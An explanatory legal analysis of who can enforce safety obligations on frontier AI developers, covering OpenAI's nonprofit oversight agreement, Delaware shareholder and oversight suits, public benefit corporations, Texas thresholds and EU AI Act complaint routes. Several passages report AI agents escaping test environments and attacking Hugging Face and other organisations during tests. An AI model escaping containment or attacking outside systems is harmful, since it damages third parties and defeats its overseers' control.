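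The agreement does not expressly mention stopping a training run. The committee's authority over "development" and its power to require safeguards could reasonably cover that step, and a lawyer for the attorney general would argue that they do. OpenAI could answer that the parties named halting a release as the most the committee can do. The contract might settle the point. OpenAI has not made it public, but the attorney general has a right to a copy.

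Several provisions help the attorney general notice problems. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The office then has time to go to court, but it cannot veto the change. The nonprofit can also give up its special shares, which would end its control of the company.

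### Is OpenAI keeping its commitments?

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at the nonprofits Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, which mostly means there was no public evidence of a breach. The table shows the commitments that bear most directly on safety.

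| Commitment | Assessment in September 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | AI agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents |
| Committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | Contract not public |
| Committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's evidence that it had delayed models |
| Company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
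| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet, deadline in late October |
| Company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | First report not yet due |

Advocates who opposed the restructuring wrote the paper without access to the company's records. Their argument that the mission-only rule was breached relies mainly on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which also led to California's nuisance suit. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. This is good evidence of a bad safety decision but weaker evidence of a breach, because staff can underestimate a danger without thinking about money, and the rule applies to directors. There is no public evidence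 that the directors knew about the activity before the attack.

OpenAI has some evidence on its side. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and slowed some of its training. The critics reply that a committee of part-time board members cannot supervise a company of this size without its own staff. This is their most persuasive point because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives.

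Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony at the trial that lent the critics some support. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the company employs the researchers. But the agreements give the nonprofit final authority over safety, and at the time of the September report every director of the company also sat on the nonprofit's board.

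### If an attorney general does not act

The California agreement is between the attorney general and OpenAI, applies only to them, and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Members of the public can rarely enforce a contract that the government made for their benefit. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had promised the government to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held that residents who never got the jobs could not sue the companies. A San Franciscan who thinks that OpenAI's board put sales before safety would be in an even weaker position, because no one promised her anything as specific as a job.

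The donor could ask the California attorney general for permission to sue as a relator. The attorney general would read her proposed complaint, hear OpenAI's objections and decide whether the suit served the public interest. If the office had already declined to sue because it was short of lawyers, it might still agree. It would refuse if it thought OpenAI had kept its promises, and judges are very reluctant to overrule a refusal.

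The attorney general and OpenAI could also end the memorandum by mutual written consent, and the text does not require a hearing or public notice. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, so voters can object at the next election, but few will choose a candidate because of a safety committee's contract.

Among the remaining possible plaintiffs are insiders. A director of the nonprofit could sue in California if she believed her colleagues had ignored the mission when they approved a model, and she could seek damages and an order to stop the release. Kolter, who has heard the company's safety reports and has no duty to its shareholders, would be an obvious candidate. But directors who object that strongly usually resign, which removes them from California's list of people who can sue.

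Charity law is much less useful against OpenAI's competitors. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not grow out of charities, so an attorney general worried about their next model would have no charitable assets to protect and would have to rely on other law.

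## Shareholders and directors: suits inside the AI companies

Even at an AI company that did not grow out of a charity, company law lets a shareholder sue the directors over harm to the company. She therefore does not need the kind of personal injury that Hunt lacked. She can usually sue in a state court, where Article III does not apply. For many large American companies, that court is Delaware's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide business disputes without a jury. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.

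A shareholder who fears advanced AI has to base her complaint on the company's interests. Harm to everyone else normally matters only if it costs the company money. Public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the public, are a partial exception.

### The steps of a derivative suit

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues in the company's name, usually against its directors. Suppose the directors of an AI developer ignore warnings about poor security. An agent the company is testing breaks into a bank, and the company pays the bank $3 billion. The company may have a claim against the directors for that loss, but the directors decide whether the company sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf instead. Any money she wins goes to the company, so she gains only through the value of her shares.

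The shareholder must have owned shares when the directors did wrong, under the rule in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 327*. This keeps people from buying shares to sue over something that has already happened. One share is enough, according to H2O's *DGCL § 327*, a teaching text. She must also keep her shares until the case ends. If another company buys the developer for cash before then, she normally loses the right to continue.

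Next she must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Most shareholders try to show futility, because in Delaware a shareholder who asks the board concedes that it can decide fairly, and judges rarely overturn its refusal. Since a 2021 case about Facebook, the court has considered whether each director gained personally from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or depends on someone in either position. The suit can go ahead if any of these is true of at least half the board, which means four directors out of seven. The shareholder has to show this with specific facts before she can question anyone under oath.

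A shareholder who sues directors also has to overcome the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. If she cannot rebut that presumption, the decision stands unless it was irrational. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so in practice she has to prove disloyalty or bad faith to win damages.

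If a board read a risk assessment for a new training run, questioned the head of security for an hour and voted to begin, a court would almost certainly leave that decision alone, even if the model later caused a disaster. It would do the same if the board voted to wait a year and a competitor then took half the company's customers.

### Directors who fail to watch

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it gives less protection to directors who never considered a problem. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a health care company that paid about $250 million after employees illegally paid doctors to refer patients. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors fail in this duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously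 ignore its reports. Either way, the shareholder has to prove bad faith, and for two decades judges dismissed nearly all of these claims.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made suits over failures of board oversight more realistic. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had to recall all its products after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria in the factories for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular procedure for hearing about food safety, and no record in its minutes of discussing it regularly. The company pointed out that it had complied with government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that managers' contact with inspectors was no substitute for board oversight of food safety, which it called "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

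Two years later the Court of Chancery applied this to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors at first treated the Lion Air crash of October 2018 largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety.

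A judge deciding whether AI safety is mission critical would probably ask how much the company depends on one product, whether failures could kill people, and what the company itself had acknowledged. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that safety is not mission critical. It earns most of its money from one family of models, and it has warned that the technology could kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report. It would be harder to show that safety is mission critical at Google, which has many other businesses, but its directors would be unwise to rely on that.

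Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI has the safety committee that Zico Kolter chairs. A shareholder could hardly claim that either company had no reporting system, so she would need the second kind of claim, with evidence that directors knew of a danger and deliberately did nothing.

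A shareholder's most useful evidence would be a test report showing that a model had escaped its test environment, proof that the directors received it, and minutes of later meetings at which nobody followed it up. OpenAI's conduct before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit this pattern, because the public evidence concerns what the staff knew rather than what the directors knew. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that the duty of oversight also binds officers, so a shareholder might do better to sue the executive in charge of security.

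Shareholders who prove that directors ignored a danger may still lose if the company broke no law. In 2020 Russian hackers secretly altered software sold by SolarWinds to reach its customers. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical but dismissed the shareholders' oversight claim. The directors had not knowingly let the company break the law, and the judge was reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to manage a business risk. An AI developer's directors might use the same defence. That has become harder in California, where a 2025 law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A shareholder could use a breach of that law as evidence, even if only officials can enforce it.

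Shareholders usually bring oversight suits after a disaster, because the company must already have suffered a loss. A shareholder who sues earlier has little to claim, though the threat of a suit may make directors more careful about the next training run.

### Inspecting the company's records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder demand a company's records before suing, which no outsider in the earlier cases could do. She must have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. She needs some credible basis for suspicion but does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The Blue Bell plaintiff used board minutes obtained this way, and the Boeing plaintiffs obtained more than 44,000 documents, including directors' emails.

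Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21. Shareholders can now normally get a fixed list of formal records, including the charter, board and committee minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, and recent financial statements. A judge can order more only if the shareholder proves a compelling need with clear and convincing evidence. If the minutes are missing, the judge can order the closest equivalent records.

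The change barely weakens a claim like the one against Blue Bell, because minutes that never mention a subject show that the board did not discuss it. It makes a claim like the one against Boeing much harder, since people reveal more in emails than in minutes that lawyers have checked. If Anthropic's safety committee approved a release after reading a summary of the tests, a shareholder could probably see the summary but not the engineers' messages about what it left out.

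The other half of SB 21 protects deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, if independent directors or independent shareholders properly approve them. It could matter if, for example, a developer bought computing power from its chief executive's other company. It does not protect directors who ignore a safety problem, because no such deal is involved.

### Public benefit corporations

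Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

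The intended beneficiaries cannot enforce that balance. Under Section 365, directors do not owe someone a duty merely because she has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A nurse whose hospital goes offline after an attack that used an Anthropic model may have a claim under other laws, but she cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) shows that the earlier version covered only derivative suits. The current text covers any type of action, so a small shareholder can no longer avoid the minimum by arguing that she is suing directly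 on her own behalf.

Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) put the price at $83 a share. That valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Two percent of the company would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative applies:

- $2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,097 shares, rounded up

In May, when Anthropic was still private, investors valued it at $965 billion, so the minimum stake was about $19.3 billion, which only some of its largest investors held. A hundred people with $20,000 of shares each can now meet the requirement together.

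OpenAI is different because its shares do not trade on an exchange. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed for a listing but had not set a date, and it seems not to have listed by early December. At the $852 billion valuation reported during Musk's trial, the 2% stake needed to sue is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own enough shares to sue, but most employees and smaller investors would have to combine their holdings. If OpenAI lists its shares, the requirement will fall to $2 million.

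Section 367's 2% minimum applies only to suits over the balance. A shareholder with one share can still bring an ordinary derivative suit, including an oversight claim. Directors would probably argue that a complaint about safety is really a complaint about the balance, and the court would have to decide whether it was. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues replaces the balance in those decisions, so the 2% minimum might not apply to suits over that rule. No court seems to have ruled on this.

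Even if a shareholder meets the minimum, directors can easily pass the legal test. They satisfy section 365 if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning stock in the company is not by itself a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who balance interests poorly have not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so they will usually owe no damages. The shareholder could still ask for a court order.

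For example, Anthropic's security staff might ask for two more months to test a model, and the directors might give them two weeks. If the directors had read and discussed the staff's reasons, a court would almost certainly uphold the decision. A shareholder's challenge would be stronger if the directors had never asked why the staff wanted the time.

The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses and how well it has met them. The directors choose the objectives and the standards, and the report need not be public unless the charter or bylaws require it. Even so, a shareholder could check the minutes for decisions in which the directors ignored the reported standards.

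### Suing for caution or for speed

In most shareholder suits, the plaintiffs' financial interest lies in faster AI development. In June 2024 a pension fund and other shareholders sued Elon Musk in Delaware on behalf of Tesla, complaining that he had founded xAI as a competitor and diverted AI staff and scarce chips to it. They wanted Tesla to own the benefits of more powerful AI and did not object to its development.

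Directors of an ordinary company who held back a model purely for humanity's sake would run some legal risk. In a 2010 case about the classified advertising website Craigslist, the Court of Chancery held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. Careful directors would avoid the problem by recording that an unsafe release might lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

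A public benefit corporation gives cautious directors more protection. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk as an owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says she thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive.

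A shareholder could argue that even her financial interests favour caution, because a catastrophe would destroy everything else she owns. James McRitchie, who held shares in Meta and many other companies, made a similar argument about the wider economic harm he thought Meta caused. The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a diversified portfolio. That ruling concerned an ordinary company, but at a public benefit corporation, a shareholder with enough shares could instead rely on the interests of the people affected.

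A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must also fairly represent the company's interests. If she openly wants to stop AI development, the defendants could say that she bought her shares to harm its business.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, who can elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. The trustees choose their own successors.

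*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a legal design based on a trust that has a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public cannot, even though the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity. The company's power is of limited use, because directors elected by the trustees would have to decide whether to sue the trustees.

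A director whom Anthropic's trustees had elected resigned in May this year, leaving them a seat to fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the seat was still vacant in October. If the trustees left a seat empty for years, a qualifying group of shareholders could presumably ask a court to make them fill it. The group could not ask the court to make them halt a training run, since the trustees' main power is to choose directors.

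An attorney general might argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is a charity and subject to the office's supervision. Members of the public could then write to the attorney general, as OpenAI's critics did. But the trust owns one share with no right to profits, so there are no donations to protect, and no attorney general seems to have made the argument.

The trustees' independence also depends on who can remove their powers. The charter as it stood in October did not let other shareholders override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. According to a paper described by Fortune (2026), the main difference from OpenAI's arrangement is that investors can end the trust by a supermajority. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing for the share offering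 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

The trust also makes derivative suits harder. A plaintiff must show that at least half the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue, and trustees with no financial stake elect most of Anthropic's directors. If the founders had pushed through a reckless release, the court might let those directors decide whether to sue.

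### Directors who disagree

A director who thinks the company is moving too fast has little need to go to court if most of her colleagues agree. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep the staff and investors on their side.

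A director in the minority has fewer options. In Delaware she needs shares of her own to sue on the company's behalf. But she has broad rights to see company records, which SB 21 did not limit in the same way, and she can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an election or removal of a director was valid. If Anthropic's investors or founders tried to remove directors without following the charter, a director could contest that immediately.

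### Texas and SpaceX

Companies can choose which state's law governs disputes between their shareholders and directors. SpaceX, which became the parent of xAI in February 2026, is a Texas corporation. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's bylaws will set the minimum at 3%. It adds that a federal judge has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, though other courts could disagree.

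The stake needed is worth about $53 billion at SpaceX's offering valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor funds lawsuits, so it has an interest in the matter, but its arithmetic is right. Deminor quotes pension fund officials who thought that Musk, who is also the most likely defendant, was probably the only person who could meet the requirement.

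| Company | Status | Suit | Minimum stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed | Over the balance | $2 million |
| Anthropic | Listed | Other derivative suit | One share |
| OpenAI | Private | Over the balance | About $17 billion |
| OpenAI | Private | Other derivative suit | One share |
| SpaceX | Listed | Any derivative suit | About $53 billion |

Texas also makes the case harder to win. A shareholder must prove that the director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. It is uncertain whether directors who avoided learning about a danger would be liable under that test. According to The Texas Lawbook, the same law also narrows shareholders' rights to inspect records.

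A SpaceX shareholder who thinks the company risks large penalties by running turbines without air permits in Mississippi cannot realistically sue the directors over it, but the NAACP can sue the company without owning shares.

Supporters of such thresholds can fairly argue that people with trivial holdings sometimes sue mainly to earn fees for their lawyers. A threshold of $2 million, which the law already uses for public benefit corporations, would discourage many of these suits. But at SpaceX's valuation, a 3% threshold also excludes most of the world's largest investors.

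### What companies tell investors about safety

Investors can also sue on their own behalf if a company misled them. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, a plaintiff must show that they bought or sold shares, that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. People who buy shares issued in a public offering have an easier claim if the offering documents were false, because they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

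Many of the AI securities suits of 2025 accused companies of exaggerating what their products could do. That June, a shareholder sued Apple for allegedly overstating how soon it could add advanced AI to Siri. A suit against Tesla concerned safety more directly. Tesla had begun testing driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, in June, and videos showed cars speeding, braking suddenly and entering the wrong lane. The company lost about $68 billion in market value over two trading days, and in August a shareholder sued it and Elon Musk for allegedly hiding the danger.

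Until 2026 few people could have brought such a case against a company that mainly develops frontier models, because the best known were private. No court seems to have decided one yet. An Anthropic shareholder would need evidence that the company made a specific false statement, for instance that it tests every model for a certain ability before release. A stated aim to develop AI responsibly is probably too vague.

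These suits punish false statements rather than dangerous decisions, so a company can protect itself by warning investors more bluntly and then training the same model. But other plaintiffs can quote those warnings against the company, as the four nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 did with Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down the danger, so Anthropic may be criticized both for disclosing the danger and for understating it.

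SpaceX's bylaws also limit these suits. They bar shareholders from suing as a class and send most fraud claims to private arbitration, the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Manesh notes that courts have yet to decide whether the company can impose these restrictions. If they allow it, an investor who lost $2,000 because SpaceX hid a safety problem at xAI would have to pursue the claim alone, and a lawyer would cost more than the claim was worth.

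## The European Union: complaints to regulators and a narrow door to court

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a regulator with specific legal duties to enforce rules on the developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives this job to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. A European who fears a new model can therefore write to the AI Office. She is in a much weaker position if the office does nothing, because the EU's own courts are stricter than American ones about who may challenge a decision that concerns somebody else.

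### What the Commission can do

The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Under Articles 53 to 55, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market (the "provider") must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test and secure them, reduce "systemic" risks such as loss of control, and report serious incidents.

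Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets officials evaluating a model demand its weights and the same access as the company's own staff.

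Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that fines are the most it can impose. But Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the new regulation allows urgent orders "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". A developer that received such an order might argue that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not grant.

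Neither text mentions stopping a training run. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duties begin when it starts the model's main training run. Officials could therefore perhaps ask for safeguards partway through, but they could not simply forbid the run.

### Who can complain, and what they can insist on

| Who | Main condition | What they can insist on |
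|---|---|---|
| Anyone (Article 85) | "Grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" | That the authority take the complaint into account |
| Downstream provider (Article 89) | A "duly reasoned" complaint about a model's provider | A hearing before the Commission closes a case that the complaint started |
| Scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | Nothing, since the Commission "may" then act |
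| Approved consumer organisation | An infringement that may harm consumers collectively | A ruling from a national court |

Article 85 seems to give the broadest right to complain. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a complainant does not need any particular interest in the matter. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A woman in Riga could use it to complain that a model developer hid the fact that its own chatbot was a machine, but not that the developer tested the underlying model carelessly, which probably worries her more.

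A person who complains about an AI system has fewer rights than under EU data protection law, where she can take the authority to court if it ignores her complaint for three months. When a national authority reports a suspect AI system, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the AI Office to say within four months whether it will act, and if not, why, but there is no such deadline for complaints from individuals.

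Complaints about models are for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on those models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits complaints to models already on the EU market, so nobody can use the channel to object to a model still in training. Complainants must give their names. PPC Land points out that the company complained about may read the file, which could deter a small firm that depends on that company's model.

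According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the definition of a downstream provider is broad and covers anyone who provides an AI system that integrates a model, even if the system is free. A campaign group that offered the public a simple chatbot built on a developer's model might qualify. The Commission could object that the group built the chatbot only to complain, but the text doesn't mention motives.

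The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that a simple majority of them must support an alert. The panel can raise a danger that no customer has noticed, but it has no further recourse if the Commission disagrees. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use a separate, anonymous channel, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

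Only the route in the last row of the table gives anyone a right to a decision. The AI Act amended the EU's 2020 directive on collective consumer actions, as the full title in EU Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) shows. Under that directive, organisations approved by a member state can sue a company for breaking listed EU laws. They can seek an order to stop a practice without proving that any consumer has lost money, so the problem that defeated Hunt largely disappears.

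A Dutch consumer organisation could ask a Dutch court to stop a company from selling a chatbot whose model it had never properly evaluated. The company would reply that Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on models. The organisation could answer that this excludes only national regulators, not national courts. No court seems to have ruled on this. The organisation would also have to show a threat to people as consumers, which is easier for a product on sale than for a training run.

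### The clementine importer

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out who may ask the EU's courts in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision. The person the decision is addressed to can always sue, normally within two months. Zalando, an online clothes shop, sued after the Commission put it under the strictest rules for online platforms, and lost on the merits in September 2025. Anyone else must show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them.

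The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963). West Germany wanted to lower its duty on imported clementines, and the Commission refused permission. Plaumann, a Hamburg fruit importer who would have paid less, challenged the refusal. The Court of Justice held that a person to whom a decision is not addressed must have attributes "peculiar" to him, or be in a situation that sets him apart from everybody else as clearly as if the decision had named him. Plaumann failed because anyone could import clementines.

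Under this test, a plaintiff's case is weaker if many people share her injury. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a case in which families from several countries, including Portugal and Kenya, argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. They said that drought and heat had affected each of them differently. The Court replied that this was true of everyone, so it did not single them out. An American judge might have accepted their losses as injuries, as the judges in *Juliana* did, and turned to the other parts of the American standing test.

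In 2002 Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the Court, argued that under this rule, the more people a measure harmed, the less likely it was that any of them could sue. He proposed allowing a suit if the measure had a substantial adverse effect on the plaintiff. The judges refused, saying that only the member states could change the Treaty and that national courts could fill the gap. The states later dropped the requirement of individual concern for some general rules, but it still applies when others challenge a decision about a single company.

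### A case that the Commission closes

Suppose the Commission opens a case against a developer for failing to secure a dangerous model, investigates for eight months and finds no grounds for a fine. It must close the case by a formal decision. Three outsiders think that decision is wrong.

The first is a nurse in Lyon who uses the developer's chatbot every day. She is in Plaumann's position, since anyone can open an account. The closure also doesn't change her legal rights, so it probably does not concern her directly either. She can send the Commission new evidence. It may reopen a case if its decision rested on incomplete information, but it doesn't have to.

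The second is a French company that makes a competing model. Losing sales to a careless competitor is not enough by itself, but a precedent from the law on state subsidies could help. French fertiliser makers had complained that their Dutch competitors were getting cheap gas, and the Commission opened a case and then closed it. In *Cofaz v. Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice let the French companies challenge the closure because they had made the complaint and taken part in the procedure, and might have suffered significantly in the market.

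A company that builds products on the developer's model would fit the *Cofaz* precedent better than one that only competes with the developer. If the company's complaint started the case, the Commission has to hear its views before closing the case. The company would still need to show a serious commercial effect, such as hospitals cancelling contracts after a security failure. A judge might also decide that *Cofaz* applies only in competition law, not under a safety statute.

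The third is a campaign group. In 1998 the Court of Justice ruled that Greenpeace and local residents could not challenge EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands. It held that the residents were affected like anyone else living there, and that an association had no better claim than they did. The group with its own chatbot might win a hearing before the closure, but it would struggle to show that the decision had damaged its position in a market.

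If one of the three did get to court, the judges could annul the closure, and the Commission would have to reconsider. The judges could not themselves fine the developer.

### When nothing happens

If the Commission never opens a case, the complainant has no closing decision to challenge. Article 265 of the Treaty allows an action for failure to act. The complainant must first call on the Commission to act, wait two months, and sue within the next two. But once the Commission replies and sets out its position, even by refusing to act, there is no longer a failure to act. The complainant must also show that the Commission had a duty to adopt an act addressed to her or of direct and individual concern to her, and Article 89 does not require the Commission to open a case when it receives a complaint.

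In *Star Fruit v. Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader tried to make the Commission take action against France for restricting imports. The Court of Justice held that the Commission was free to decide whether to act and that nobody could force it to. The case involved a member state, not a company, but the Commission would surely cite it.

The other way to reach the Court of Justice is through a national court, which can refer questions about EU law to it. The national court usually has to be deciding a real dispute, and the Plaumann test does not apply. This route works well when a national authority carries out an EU decision, because people can challenge what the authority did. It works badly for frontier AI because the Commission enforces the rules for AI models itself, and when it closes a case, national authorities have nothing to carry out.

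So the plaintiff would have to sue the developer. EU judges have sometimes let private people rely on rules that seem written for officials. In 2002 they allowed a grape grower to enforce EU quality standards against a competitor in an English court, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that EU rules on car approval also protect individual buyers whose diesel engines cheated emissions tests. Someone whose medical records leaked because a developer had ignored Article 55 could make a similar argument. She would need a real loss, and much else would depend on national law.

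### Why environmental groups have an easier path

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU has joined, requires public access to courts in environmental matters. In 2017 the committee that monitors the treaty found that the EU was breaking it, partly because of the *Plaumann* test. In 2021 the EU widened a procedure called internal review.

An environmental organisation that has existed for more than two years can ask the Commission to reconsider an act that breaks environmental law. The Commission has to reply, and the organisation can challenge the reply in court without passing the *Plaumann* test, because the reply is addressed to it. In 2021 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, won a case this way over the European Investment Bank's refusal to review its financing of a biomass power station in Spain. Since 2023 ordinary people have been able to use the procedure too,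 for example with the support of 4,000 residents from at least five member states.

American citizen suits go further in one respect, because they let private people sue the polluter. Internal review is aimed only at EU bodies.

A group worried about AI might try to use this procedure. EU law defines environmental law broadly enough to include some rules that protect human health, and environmental protection is among the AI Act's stated aims. A challenge over a developer's failure to document its energy use might succeed, but one over hacking or loss of control looks much weaker. The procedure also excludes some enforcement decisions, such as those in competition cases, and the Commission would probably argue that closing an AI case is similar.

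The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, took another approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court rejected the four individuals' complaints. An individual had to show intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for individual protection, and none of the four had a medical condition so critical that ordinary precautions against heat could not help.

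But the Strasbourg court accepted the association because it was lawfully established, dedicated to protecting people from climate change, and able to represent them. Unlike the NAACP, the association did not have to show that any member could have sued alone. The court then held, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

An association of people who fear advanced AI may not get the same treatment, because the judges tied their rule to climate change. They relied on a scientific consensus about its causes and on the burden it places on future generations. The argument about future generations might apply to AI, but a comparable scientific consensus would be harder to show. Such a case would also have to accuse a state of failing to protect people, since nobody can sue a company in Strasbourg.

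### The planned cases and the research exemption

The Commission may soon test its powers. In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

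On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. So no case was open by 6 December.

The dispute is about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's models were still unreleased. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an accidental escape is not obviously one.

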